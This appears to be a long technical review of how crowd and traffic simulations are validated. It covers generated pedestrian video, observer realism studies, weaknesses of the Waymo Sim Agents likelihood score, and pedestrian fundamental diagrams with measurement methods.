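A video-generation model turns text or a still picture into a short video. It produces pictures that resemble those in its training videos and has no agents in the sense used so far. The Edinburgh clips showed only movement, but generated video also has convincing clothes, light and buildings, which may distract viewers from the way people move.

In *Can Image-To-Video Models Simulate Pedestrian Dynamics?*, Appelle and Lynch (2025) gave three image-to-video models still frames from well-known pedestrian recordings and had them produce five seconds of video from each. They write that the results "appear natural at first glance", but on closer inspection some people suddenly vanished.

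To measure the movement, Appelle and Lynch used a tracking program that draws a box around each person and follows it from frame to frame. The middle of the box's lower edge approximates where the person touches the ground. The pedestrian recordings come with a formula that converts points in the picture into positions on the ground in metres. Appelle and Lynch discarded the generated videos in which the camera moved and applied the formula to the rest. They also ran the tracker on the original recordings, so that its errors would affect both sides of the comparison.

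The table gives the results for a scene on a university campus. A person counts as standing still if they end up less than 0.2 m from where they started. The passing distance is the smallest distance between two people who approach each other.

| | Recording | Wan2.1 | CogVideoX1.5 | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People standing still | 27% | 35% | 40% | 26% |
| Average speed | 1.30 m/s | 1.03 m/s | 1.01 m/s | 0.89 m/s |
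| Distance walked | 3.80 m | 2.33 m | 2.24 m | 2.76 m |
| Passing distance | 1.57 m | 2.46 m | 2.80 m | 1.78 m |

In this scene, all three models made people walk too slowly and pass each other too far apart. HunyuanVideo had nearly the right share of people standing still, but the slowest walkers. In another scene, CogVideoX1.5's pedestrians averaged 2.43 m/s, close to running, while real people averaged 1.29 m/s. This is probably because the model drew people too large for their surroundings. A casual viewer would probably not notice whether strangers pass each other at 1.6 m or 2.5 m.

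*PEDRA* (Appelle and Lynch, 2025) extended the comparison to five models and to videos made from text alone. Each model produced 900 videos from text alone, showing sparse, moderately busy and crowded places. The camera position in these scenes is unknown, so other programs estimated the viewpoint and the distances. If the people's average height came out below 1.4 m or above 2 m, Appelle and Lynch rescaled the scene to make it 1.7 m.

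A person counted as colliding in a frame if someone else was less than 10 cm away. This applied to 1.2% of all observations of a person in ten collections of real recordings, compared with 2.7% to 9.9% for the five models. The generated scenes contained more people on average, which explains part of the difference. But even the sparse generated scenes, with about five people in view compared with 14 in the recordings, had a rate of 1.7%. Errors in the estimated distances may have contributed. People in the generated crowds also slowed down as density rose, as real people do, but mostly stopped slowing above two or three people per square metre.

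Watching the videos and measuring them revealed different faults. Viewers could see people merge or walk through each other, and in one case a parked car began to move through a pedestrian area. HunyuanVideo's scenes often emptied as people vanished and few new ones appeared. Some crowded scenes dissolved into a flowing mass of pixels in which the tracker could not find individuals. The statistics therefore leave out some of the worst crowds, which a viewer would reject immediately.

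The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Five seconds is also too short to test how a jam forms or how people find their way across a large space.

### What observers compare with

One explanation for the Edinburgh result is that observers compare a simulation with their idea of a crowd rather than a real one. Most people know crowds from walking in them, when they attend to their own path and a few neighbours. They have rarely watched a hall from above and counted how many people stop, turn back or brush past someone. When asked what looks real, they may rely on what seems reasonable, which is that people know where they are going and keep out of each other's way.

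Observers may even see behaviour that isn't there. Giunchi, Bovo and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived realism of pedestrian crowds trajectories in VR*, simulated a busy road crossing where people walked in straight lines at constant speed. The program added one path at a time and drew a new speed for any path that would collide with an earlier one, so the simulated people never reacted to each other. When 153 participants watched videos of this crowd, they called the paths realistic or plausible in at least three-quarters of their responses. When asked whether the simulated people had changed direction to avoid collisions, 50% said yes after watching from above and 28% after watching from eye level.

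In a second experiment, 40 people wearing virtual-reality headsets saw both the straight-line crowd and one that followed real paths traced from drone footage. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average realism rating was 1.95 for the straight-line crowd and 2.03 for the real paths, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference. But the straight-line model would be useless for predicting what happens when someone blocks the crossing, because nobody in it responds to anybody else, and the ratings did not reflect this flaw.

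People's idea of a crowd is right in some respects. In *Assessing the perceived realism of agent grouping dynamics for adaptation and simulation* (2019), 78 participants judged the realism of crowds that varied in density and number of groups. Most of the settings they found most realistic matched values from recorded crowds. Participants were more tolerant of too many groups than of too few.

There is also some evidence that people can learn what to look for. In the fish study, 1,775 members of the public tried to pick out the real schools from simulated ones. Like the students, many could separate the two without knowing which was which. But 18 researchers of collective motion could identify the real fish at their first attempt, and the 119 members of the public who tried again did better the second time.

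Webster and Amos tried training in their 2021 study. Fifty people who had taken an online version of the classification test returned some months later and watched six clips they knew were real. They then judged 18 new clips from the same hall, of which six were real, six came from the social force model and six came from another walking model. Their share of correct answers rose from 27% to 60%.

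The training may not explain all of the improvement. After the first test, the website told participants how many real crowds they had identified, so those with very low scores could have worked out that they had the labels reversed. Everyone who took the second test had watched the training clips, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The mix of clips had also changed. Only a third were now real, so someone who answered "simulated" every time would have scored 67%. The published scores imply that participants did not do this, and that they recognized about 59% of the real clips and 61% of the simulated ones, which is better than guessing.

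A fixed checklist might help further if its items come from recordings. Participants who described real crowds as erratic, or simulated ones as smooth, improved greatly. Those who associated collision avoidance with real crowds, or rapid changes of direction with simulated ones, tended to get worse. A checklist based on common sense could easily include those two misleading signs. Official test procedures for evacuation software already include some visual checks, but neither of Webster and Amos's studies gave observers a checklist.

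Experts might need less help, and Webster and Amos have called for a trial with specialists in crowd dynamics. *Evaluating and Comparing Crowd Simulations* (Silva, Knob and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts agreed with the paper's own numerical score for ranking simulated crowds. That is weaker evidence than the fish test, since the score could be based on the same mistaken idea of a crowd that the experts hold.

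A simpler precaution would be to play a labelled recording next to the simulation and ask viewers only what differs. Many of the Edinburgh students could notice a difference, and with the recording labelled, viewers would not have to work out which version is real. However, the designer of a new building may not have a recording of a comparable crowd.

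## Likelihood scores on short clips of traffic

Recordings of ordinary road traffic are plentiful, and a program can compare a simulation with them without human viewers. The best-known score of this kind comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Its designers, Montali and colleagues, call simulated agents realistic if they match the distribution of behaviour in real driving, meaning the different things road users might do in a situation and how often they do each.

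Suppose that when a light turns yellow, half of the drivers approaching the junction would brake and half would drive on. A realistic simulator should produce both outcomes about equally often. But a recording of a real driver contains only one outcome, so in about half of the rollouts the simulated car ends up far from the recorded one and has a large displacement error. This is why Montali and colleagues reject displacement error as a measure of realism. They don't accept a low collision rate as proof of realism either, because a simulator in which nothing moves has no collisions.

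Displacement error and realism scores can rank programs differently. MVTE, which won the first competition in 2023, had an average displacement error of 3.86 m and a realism score of 0.645. A Waymo model that repeated its most likely prediction in all 32 rollouts had a lower error, 2.50 m, but also a lower realism score, 0.575. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), discussing training in *RLFTSim*, argue that once a simulated car is in a dangerous situation that the recorded car never faced, abruptly returning to the recorded path may be quite unrealistic.

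### From 32 rollouts to one number

The recordings come from Waymo's own cars, whose sensors track the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around them. The test uses about 44,500 clips. For each clip, participants receive a map, traffic-light data and about one second of recorded movement. They simulate the next eight seconds (80 steps) 32 times for every road user present at the start, including the Waymo car. They then upload the paths, and Waymo's program calculates nine features for each agent:

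- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, time-to-collision, and whether the agent collides.
- **Road:** distance to the road edge, and whether the agent leaves the road.

Most features have a value at every step, so 32 rollouts of 80 steps give about 2,560 values per agent. The program sorts these into a histogram and checks how common the recorded agent's values are in it. Colliding and leaving the road each have only one yes-or-no value per rollout, so each of their histograms contains 32 values.

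Suppose a recorded car slows down for a pedestrian and then speeds up again. The table shows the share of time the car spends in each of three speed ranges, in the recording and in three imaginary simulators.

| Speed | Recorded car | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m/s | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 5–10 m/s | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| 10–15 m/s | 50% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
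| Likelihood of the recorded speeds | | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.006 |

The likelihood is a geometric mean over the recorded steps. For simulator A it is $0.25^{0.25}\times0.25^{0.25}\times0.5^{0.5}\approx0.35$. Simulator C never slows down, so two of its ranges are empty. The program adds 0.1 to every range's count to avoid multiplying by zero, but C's likelihood is still tiny. A simulator scores very low if it never does what the recorded person did, and varied rollouts help to prevent this. In the 2023 results, one Waymo model scored 0.338 with 32 identical rollouts and 0.421 with varied ones.

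For a whole clip, Ahmadi and colleagues write the score as

$$R=\sum_{d}w_d\left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat P_{d,a}\!\left(k^{*}_{d,a,t}\right)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

Here $k^{*}_{d,a,t}$ is the histogram range that contains the recorded value of feature $d$ for agent $a$ at step $t$, and $\hat P_{d,a}$ is the share of simulated values in that range. $V$ is the set of all agents and steps with valid recordings, and $|V|$ is its size. The weights $w_d$ add up to one. The final score is the average of $R$ over all clips.

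Simulator A matches the recorded speeds perfectly but scores only 0.35, because the recorded car's speeds are spread over several ranges. For the same reason, a program that copied the recorded future 32 times scored only 0.722 in 2023, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. A score of 0.72 therefore does not mean that 72% of the behaviour is realistic.

The weights have changed since then. In 2023, colliding and leaving the road each counted twice as much as any other feature, and together they made up a little over a third of the score. According to Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, they now count for 25% each, and the four motion features together count for 20%. The 2025 edition also added a feature for running red lights. MVTE scored 0.645 in the original paper, 0.730 in the 2024 edition and 0.747 under the 2025 weights, so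 a higher score in a newer paper doesn't necessarily mean a better simulator. *TerraZero* (2026), a self-play simulator trained without human demonstrations, reports its results for the 2023 and 2024 editions in separate tables.

### What the score misses about the group

Each histogram pools one agent's values from all 32 rollouts. Shuffling each agent's paths among the rollouts, so that neighbours' paths no longer come from the same rollout, would therefore leave the likelihoods of the motion and road features unchanged. Only the three interaction features could change, and they cover only an agent's nearest object, the one it follows and those it hits. The score does not directly measure how a disturbance grows along a line of cars.

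The scoring program calculates time-to-collision only for an agent that is following another, so the measure ignores two cars on crossing paths at a junction. It also does a poor job of separating good simulators from bad ones. Montali and colleagues included a deliberately unrealistic simulator that placed every road user on top of the Waymo car. Its likelihood for time-to-collision was 0.734, compared with 0.832 for the winner and 0.881 for the copied recording. Most agents are probably not following anyone for most of a clip, which would make this feature easy to match by accident. Distance to the nearest object was more informative, with likelihoods of 0.000, 0.383 and 0.485 in the same order.

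The histograms also discard the order of events. In the pedestrian example, a car that slows down only after the pedestrian has crossed can have the same speed and acceleration histograms as one that slows down in time. Montali and colleagues chose this because a simulator would otherwise have to reproduce each action at the moment it happened in the recording. But the order matters for a group, such as when several drivers have to agree on who enters a junction first.

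Participants simulate only the road users present at the start, and the scoring program removes from the recording anyone who appears later. At 50 km/h a car covers 111 m in eight seconds, so new vehicles could easily reach the scene during a clip. If a recorded driver brakes for one of them, the data includes the braking but not its cause. Participants must also keep every agent in the simulation until the clip ends. Montali and colleagues planned to add arrivals and departures in a later edition.

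Eight seconds is short even for patterns that begin within a clip. A stop-and-go wave travelling at 15 km/h moves 33 m in that time, past four or five queuing cars. The clip may show a few drivers braking and moving off again, but not whether the wave lasts. In Sugiyama's ring-road experiment, the jam took about ten minutes to form.

The uploaded paths also cannot show whether agents would react to an unfamiliar driver, because participants control the Waymo car as well. One 2023 entry scored 0.608 although its agents made new decisions only every two seconds, which broke the closed-loop rule. A more direct test is to let a separate program drive the car. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) did this on the nuPlan recordings. The car's collision rate with the simulated traffic was 10.5% with a rule-based driving program and 13.1% with a learned one. For a rival simulator,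 Nexus, the rates were 34.5% and 38.3%.

### False collisions and a flawless driver

Cornelisse tested how the score responds to known changes in behaviour. On clips in which no recorded agent collided or left the road, 32 copies of the recording scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454. Adding one artificial collision to each of the 32 copies lowered the score to 0.57, but adding collisions at every step of a single copy barely changed it.

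The program checks only whether each rollout contains a collision, so ten collisions in one rollout count the same as a single collision. If all 32 rollouts contain a collision, the share of simulated rollouts without one drops to zero, and the score loses the 25% that depends on it. If only one rollout does, the share is still 31 out of 32, and the score drops by less than 0.01.

In a random sample of 5,000 clips, 4.2% of the recorded paths included an apparent collision and 16.3% appeared to leave the road. Cornelisse treats these as labelling errors, because the dataset consists of ordinary driving. A box drawn slightly too large around a car could produce a false collision, and a misplaced road edge on the map could produce a false departure. Some of the departures may be real, since people drive over kerbs and into driveways.

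Such errors can have a large effect. Suppose a clip has four scored agents and the recording falsely shows one of them colliding. If none of the four collides in any rollout, the likelihood of the false collision is about 0.003. The geometric mean over the four agents is then about 0.24, so one bad label lowers the clip's collision component by about three-quarters. For the mislabeled car, colliding at every step scores better than never colliding.

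To measure the overall effect, Cornelisse scored an imaginary driver that followed the recorded paths exactly but never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the 2025 leaderboard. The rank is approximate because the leaderboard uses different clips, and Cornelisse found that scores vary noticeably between sets of clips.

Cornelisse is mainly concerned with programs that drive real cars, for which flawless driving is ideal. Simulated traffic has a different purpose, and Montali and colleagues point out that real drivers do have collisions and close calls. However many of these a realistic simulation should contain, the labelling errors are a problem because simulators score higher for reproducing things that nobody did.

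Cornelisse still credits the benchmark for treating driving as a multi-agent activity and for comparing distributions of movement instead of exact paths. As a remedy, Cornelisse proposes reporting collisions and road departures separately from human-likeness, and including the timing of events.

### Leading scores in 2025 and 2026

Under the 2025 rules, the leading simulators score almost the same. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for theirs, while Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report 0.7865 for AutoWorld and list two others at 0.7864 and 0.7858. The standard error of such scores on the validation clips is about 0.0003, so these differences are too small to show which simulator is more realistic.

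Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that scores may be levelling off partly because of faults in the metric. They trained an existing simulator to increase the score, which raised its result on the test clips from 0.7824 to 0.7867. They also rewarded it for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, which slightly lowered its score on the validation clips, from 0.7804 to 0.7786. False collisions and road departures in the recordings could explain part of the drop, but the training may also have changed other behaviour.

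Leaderboard scores also don't reflect control, which an engineer needs to request, for example, a more aggressive driver. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a simulator that scored 0.7145 on the 2025 test and offers this control, which most of the top programs lack. *Apollo World* (2026), a simulator that also generates camera pictures, reports 0.7502, but on its own set of clips, so the score can't be compared with those on the leaderboard. Its results also illustrate the problem with displacement error. Reinforcement training cut its collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%, but the average displacement error rose from 0.74 m to 0.78 m.

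A model with a higher realism score can also collide more often. In the self-play study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation model SMART scored 0.755, and agents trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human driving scored 0.725. When each model controlled all the agents in a scene, SMART had a collision rate of 6.1%, compared with 0.2% for the self-play agents. This test favoured the self-play agents, which had trained in scenes like these, knew their destinations and were penalised for collisions.

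The score did reflect a real fault in the agents trained by self-play alone, which reached only 0.680. They drove much too fast, finishing their trips in an average of 38 steps, compared with 64 for the agents that had some human data. Their average distance along the road from the recorded driver's position at the same moment was 13.3 m, which the human data reduced to 5.6 m. The score can therefore help identify unnatural driving, even though it is a poor guide to which traffic collides least.

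### Eight seconds and one minute

Liang's 60-second runs covered SUMO and two learned simulators, whose eight-second scores come from the 2024 edition of the challenge. The dataset's clips last only nine seconds, so Liang had no recordings of the same length to compare the runs with and counted collisions and road departures instead.

| Simulator | Realism score over 8 s | Collision rate over 60 s | Off-road rate over 60 s |
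|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

TrafficBots beat SUMO over eight seconds, but over a minute its collision rate was about 50 times SUMO's. The short test gave errors little time to build up from step to step. The comparison between SUMO and SMART is less clear, because SUMO's agents left the road about a third as often as SMART's but collided slightly more. SMART also had failures late in its runs. In one example, cars turning left after about 50 seconds failed to give way to oncoming traffic, which caused several collisions.

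These rates show that SUMO is stable, but not that its traffic is realistic over a minute. As Montali and colleagues argued, a simulator can avoid collisions by having nobody move. Checking realism over a minute would need longer recordings, or measurements such as queue lengths and travel times.

SUMO scores low over eight seconds partly because it needs a route for every vehicle and the Waymo data contain none. Liang's program guessed the routes, favouring main roads. Even the best of SUMO's 32 rollouts was 5.8 m from the recorded paths on average, compared with 1.5 m for SMART. SUMO also has no standard way to represent a car reversing or manoeuvring into a car park. Liang's program kept some vehicles outside the road network stationary and moved others at a constant speed. These faults may matter much less for planning a road than for the Waymo score.

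### Comparing all moving agents

In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) object to matching each agent with its own recording because a Waymo car's sensors cannot see everything that other drivers react to. If a driver brakes for an obstacle hidden behind a lorry, the recording shows the braking but not the obstacle. A simulator trained on many such recordings may learn to stop for no reason.

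In one clip, a car slows down and then disappears from the recording after about four seconds. An existing simulator, CAT-K, kept braking the car until it stopped in the middle of an empty road. With a correction method called CRAFT, the car kept moving at a nearly constant speed. The Waymo score was 0.612 for the CAT-K version and 0.510 for the CRAFT version.

Wang and colleagues propose an additional comparison that covers all moving agents. They leave out stationary vehicles, whose boxes often overlap because of detection errors. For speed, turning speed and distance to the nearest agent, they build one histogram from the recorded traffic and one from the simulated traffic. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two histograms $p$ and $q$:

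$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}},\qquad m_k=\tfrac12(p_k+q_k)$$

Unlike the Waymo likelihood, this distance reaches its best possible value, zero, when the histograms are identical. In the earlier speed example, it would be zero for simulator A and about 0.16 for simulator B. Wang and colleagues also measure the share of moving agents involved in abnormal events and the share of scenes with at least one such event.

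| | Recording | CAT-K | CAT-K with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving agents that collide | 0.56% | 3.41% | 2.46% |
| Scenes with a collision | 5.2% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| Scenes with a traffic-light violation | 20.7% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| JSD for speed | 0 | 0.0102 | 0.0092 |
| JSD for distance to nearest agent | 0 | 0.0053 | 0.0069 |
| Waymo score | | 0.7647 | 0.7189 |

CRAFT made the traffic more realistic by most of the new measures, although the distances between agents became slightly less realistic. The Waymo score fell considerably. Wang and colleagues attribute this to CRAFT not copying recorded behaviour that makes no sense in the simulated scene. The recorded traffic also fails some of their checks, partly because they count a car that stays stopped at a green light as a traffic-light violation.

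CRAFT's Waymo score may also be lower because its rollouts vary less. CAT-K's rollouts were a reported 3.88 m from the recorded paths on average, and the best of the 32 was 1.99 m away. With CRAFT, the average was 3.55 m and the best was 3.34 m. The average and the best would be equal if all 32 rollouts were identical, so CRAFT seems to have removed much of the variety. The Waymo score penalizes this, but the combined histograms can stay nearly the same even when the model simulates only one future for each scene.

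The combined histograms also lose the link between behaviour and place. If simulated drivers went too fast in side streets and too slowly on main roads, the two errors could cancel out. The errors would still affect the Waymo score, which compares each agent with its own recording. Montali and colleagues had tried comparisons over a whole dataset and found them rather insensitive. CRAFT also learned from automatic labels for collisions, road departures and traffic-light violations. The new measures count the same kinds of event, so an improvement on those measures was to be expected.

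## The relation between density, speed and flow

The fundamental diagram relates density to speed or flow, so it shows how much people slow down where it is crowded. Separate histograms of speed and distance cannot show whether simulated people slow down in this way, as real people do.

For people walking along a corridor of width $b$, the quantities are linked by

$$J=\rho\,v\,b,\qquad J_s=\frac{J}{b}=\rho\,v$$

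where $J$ is the flow, $\rho$ is the density and $v$ is the mean speed. The flow per metre of width, $J_s$, allows comparisons between corridors of different widths.

Flow is zero on an empty floor. As density increases, flow rises to a maximum, then falls back to zero when the crowd is too packed to move. The usual reference points on the curve of flow against density are the maximum flow, the density at which it occurs, and the density at which movement stops.

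In 1993 Ulrich Weidmann summarized 25 earlier investigations in a curve that pedestrian modellers still use. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), which describes a crowd simulation with language-model agents, gives it as

$$\frac{v}{v_0}=1-e^{-\gamma\,(1/\rho\,-\,1/\rho_{\max})}$$

with $\gamma$ = 1.913 per square metre and movement stopping at $\rho_{\max}$ = 5.4 people per square metre. With Weidmann's free walking speed $v_0$ of 1.34 m/s, the flow peaks at about 1.2 people per metre per second, at a density of 1.75. A flow of 1.05 occurs both at one person per square metre and at 2.8, so someone who only counts people at a line cannot tell a light crowd from a congested one.

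The relation for a single lane of road does not include width. *An analytical solution of the Social Force Model for uni-directional flow* (Kretz, 2019) compares published road curves by scaling them, where possible, to a maximum flow of 1,800 cars per hour at 25 cars per kilometre, which implies a speed of 72 km/h. Traffic stops at 143 cars per kilometre, or one car every 7 m. These curves vary less in shape than those for pedestrians. Road measurements usually form separate branches for free and congested traffic. According to *Dependence of Empirical Fundamental Diagram on Spatial-Temporal Traffic Patterns Features*, the curve also depends on the kind of congestion and on where along the motorway the detectors are, so a curve from one stretch may be a poor standard for simulated traffic on another.

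### How measurement changes the answer

Suppose two streams of people walk side by side in the same direction. Each has one person per metre, but the first walks at 1.0 m/s and the second at 0.5 m/s. A photograph from above shows two people per metre, and their average speed is 0.75 m/s, so their combined flow is 1.5 people per second.

An observer at a line counts one fast walker every second and one slow walker every two seconds, which also gives a flow of 1.5 people per second. But two-thirds of the people who pass are fast walkers, so the average speed at the line is 0.83 m/s. Dividing the flow by this speed gives a density of 1.8 people per metre instead of 2.

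Using the harmonic mean of the speeds at the line, 0.75 m/s, would correct the error in this example, but it works less well with real crowds. In *Enhanced empirical data for the fundamental diagram and the flow through bottlenecks*, Seyfried, Boltes and colleagues (2008) calculated the diagram twice from the same recorded paths of soldiers walking in single file round a closed track. They averaged once over 30 seconds at a line and once over 4 m of track at a single moment. The results differed clearly at high densities, where waves of stopping ran through the file of soldiers. Using the harmonic mean helped, but when people kept stopping, the calculated density fluctuated wildly because it was one very small number divided by another.

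Even a photograph leaves open how to measure density. In a square of 1 m², one person stepping over the edge can change a head count from four to five. Steffen and Seyfried (2009), in *Methods for measuring pedestrian density, flow, speed and direction with minimal scatter*, use a Voronoi diagram instead, which gives each person the patch of floor nearest to them. If person $i$ has a patch of area $A_i$, the density $p(\mathbf{x})$ at every point in it is $1/A_i$. The Voronoi density of a measuring area $A$ is the average over that area:

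$$D_V=\frac{1}{|A|}\int_A p(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x}$$

Voronoi density gives each person the patch of ground that is closer to them than to anyone else, and someone with half their patch inside the measurement square counts as half a person. In a crowd that Steffen and Seyfried recorded, head counts in a 1 m² square averaged 4.06 with a standard deviation of 0.88, while the Voronoi density averaged 3.90 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Patches at the edge of a crowd could extend indefinitely, so Steffen and Seyfried limited each patch to 2 m², a somewhat arbitrary choice that affected only a few people.

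Speed needs a definition too. *How many people can simultaneously move through a pedestrian space?* (2019) uses only the part of each person's velocity that points along the corridor, so someone who steps sideways to let others past adds to the density but not to the flow.

The choice of measurement method matters less when nobody has to stop. *Transitions in pedestrian fundamental diagrams of straight corridors and T-junctions* (Zhang, Klingsch and colleagues, 2011) compares four methods on the same paths, taken from experiments in which up to 350 people walked through corridors in an exhibition hall in Düsseldorf. Below 3.5 people per square metre, the methods gave much the same average curves, but the scatter differed. At about one person per square metre, the standard deviation of speed was 0.175 m/s with head counts and 0.120 m/s with Voronoi densities.

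### Reference data that disagree

A modeller who wants to test a simulator against "the" fundamental diagram has to choose one. Reviewing handbooks and measurements, Schadschneider and Seyfried (2010), in *Empirical results for pedestrian dynamics and their implications for cellular automata models*, found these ranges:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow (people per metre per second) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
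| Density at maximum flow (people per square metre) | 1.75 | 7 |
| Density at which movement stops (people per square metre) | 3.8 | 10 |

In one source, the crowd is at a standstill at four people per square metre, while in another the flow is still rising at that density. If 1,000 people leave through a corridor 2 m wide, the two sources' maximum flows give exit times of about seven minutes and just under five. Newer data have not narrowed the range. Kretz's collection, which includes studies from 2017 and 2018, has maximum flows of up to nearly 3 people per second per metre of width.

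Researchers have proposed many causes, including culture, the purpose of the walk (commuting or shopping), how hurried people are, and whether everyone walks in the same direction. Direction affects Weidmann's curve because, according to Seyfried and colleagues, most of its data above 1.8 people per square metre come from crowds walking in several directions. Some researchers think this mix of directions makes little difference, while others have measured a lower flow when more people walk one way than the other.

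Helbing and two co-authors attributed the gap between Weidmann's curve and their own data to cultural and population differences. But measurements of strictly one-way streams in the London Underground and in Osaka's business district agree well, which makes culture less likely to be the main cause. Most published curves also lack error margins, so it is hard to tell how much they really contradict each other.

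### What controlled experiments settled

The simplest crowd is a line of people who cannot overtake. *The Fundamental Diagram of Pedestrian Movement Revisited* (Seyfried, Steffen and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which students and staff walked in such a line round a 17.3 m oval track. The researchers told them not to hurry. A person walking alone averaged 1.24 m/s. In the table, flow is density times speed.

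| People on the track | Density (per metre) | Mean speed (m/s) | Flow (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 1.71 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 34 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The length of track $d$ that each person takes up, in metres, grows steadily with speed:

$$d=0.36+1.06\,v$$

Someone walking at 0.5 m/s takes up 0.89 m. To compare this with crowds on an open floor, the researchers had to assume a lane width for each walker. For every plausible width, the result was close to Weidmann's curve between one and five people per square metre. This suggests that people slow down mainly because of the person in front, and that jostling from the side matters little.

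*Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures* (Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty, 2009) tested the cultural explanation by repeating the oval experiment in Kanpur, India, with the same track size and numbers of people. Walking alone, the Indian participants were about as fast as the Germans, at 1.27 m/s, but in a line they kept closer together. At 1.5 people per metre, the fitted lines give 0.50 m/s for the Indian group and 0.29 m/s for the German one. Doubling the track length made no significant difference.

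Chattaraj and colleagues attribute the difference to culture, but the Indian group was all male and the German group was mixed, which may matter. *Influence of Gender Composition in Pedestrian Single-File Experiments* (2023) describes earlier work that concluded gender could be neglected, but reports from new experiments that, at high densities, the distance people keep depends on the gender of their neighbours. The Kanpur experiment shows that two groups of people can have different diagrams under nearly identical conditions, but it doesn't show why.

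The line fitted to French data in *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) also gives 0.29 m/s at 1.5 people per metre, but its slope is different. Extended to zero speed, the lines give 2.2 people per metre for France, 2.8 for Germany and 4.5 for India. Stopping densities estimated by extending a fitted line are therefore unreliable, which may be one reason why published values differ so much. *Comprehensive Review and New Analysis Software for Single-file Pedestrian Experiments* (Subaih, Tordeux and Chraibi, 2024) still lists which factors shape the diagram as an open question. Experimenters have also tested the effects of age, background music, low ceilings and social distancing.

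The effect of geometry was clearer in the Düsseldorf corridors. At the same density, corridors 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 m wide had the same flow per metre of width, at least below 3.5 people per square metre. At a T-junction, people walked more slowly before the two streams merged than they did in a straight corridor at the same density. After the merger, their speed matched that in the straight corridor.

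Zhang and colleagues could produce high densities only by narrowing the exit, and the curve has a break at about two people per square metre, where the runs with narrowed exits begin. The dense part of the diagram thus describes people queuing for an exit a few metres ahead. This fits Steffen and Seyfried's observation that people with the same amount of space walk at different speeds in front of a bottleneck and inside it, probably because they anticipate what comes next. Measured flows through bottlenecks can even exceed the maximum of the corridor diagram, which Schadschneider and Seyfried call surprising. A simulator that matches the corridor diagram may therefore still misrepresent how people move through a door.

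### Testing a simulator on the diagram

The relation between density, speed and flow depends on the people, the place and the measurement method, so testers should compare a simulated crowd with a specific experiment rather than a handbook curve. They should reproduce the experiment's geometry, measure in the same place with the same method, and leave out the start and end of each run. They should compare the spread of speeds at each density as well as the mean, and include some densities outside the range used to calibrate or train the model.

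Some models get even the basic shape of the flow curve wrong. In the basic floor field model, people occupy cells of 40 by 40 cm and move at most one cell per time step, into an empty cell. Each time someone moves forward, an empty cell moves back, so a few gaps in a full corridor produce about the same flow as a few people in an empty one. The flow curve is therefore nearly symmetric, with its maximum at about half the stopping density, whereas Weidmann's curve peaks at about a third. When agents can move several cells per step, the peak shifts to a lower density, closer to Weidmann's.

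The social force model has a related fault. Seyfried, Steffen and Lippert, in *Basics of Modelling the Pedestrian Flow*, simulated a one-dimensional version on the 17.3 m oval. When each walker needed a fixed length of 0.36 m, the speed curve had the wrong shape. With a repulsive force acting at a distance, the curve also had a gap at about 1.2 people per metre, where waves of high density formed. There was no sign of these waves in the oval experiment. When the length grew with speed, as $d=0.36+b\,v$, the curve could fit the measurements. The simulated diagram in the *Generalized Centrifugal Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (2010) also took the right shape once the space a walker needs grew with speed.

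But the model reproduced the right average on the oval only with $b$ = 0.56 s, although the experiment itself gives 1.06 s. The simulated walkers' need for space therefore grew with speed about half as fast as it should. With the measured value, the simulated curve was wrong. Seyfried and colleagues suspect this is because their agents react only to the next person, while real people also look further ahead and walk more smoothly.

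Zhang, Britto and colleagues (2015) tested PEDFLOW, a force-based program that a German engineering firm uses, more thoroughly in *Quantitative validation of PEDFLOW for description of unidirectional pedestrian dynamics*. They simulated all 28 runs in the Düsseldorf corridors with one set of parameters, fed people in at the recorded rate and calculated Voronoi densities in the same measuring area. They report good agreement below three people per square metre, but also that simulated speeds and flows were too low between one and two, which is a large part of that range and includes the peak of Weidmann's curve. At higher densities, agreement was good only in the two wider corridors. The team also changed the model several times in response to the comparison. Because they used the same runs to improve the program and to judge it, the test is closer to calibration than to validation by the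 definitions used for other models.

Learned models do better on some of these points. In *Improved visual-information-driven model for crowd simulation and its modular application*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recordings from bottlenecks, corridors, corners and T-junctions. For the corridors, they trained it on widths of 1.8 and 2.4 m and tested it at 3.0 m. The network's diagrams were closer to the experiments than those of the social force model, whose walkers went too fast where real people were slow. The network's mean error in travel time was 0.46 s in the corridor and 1.78 s at the bottleneck, compared with 1.04 s and 5.37 s for the social force model.

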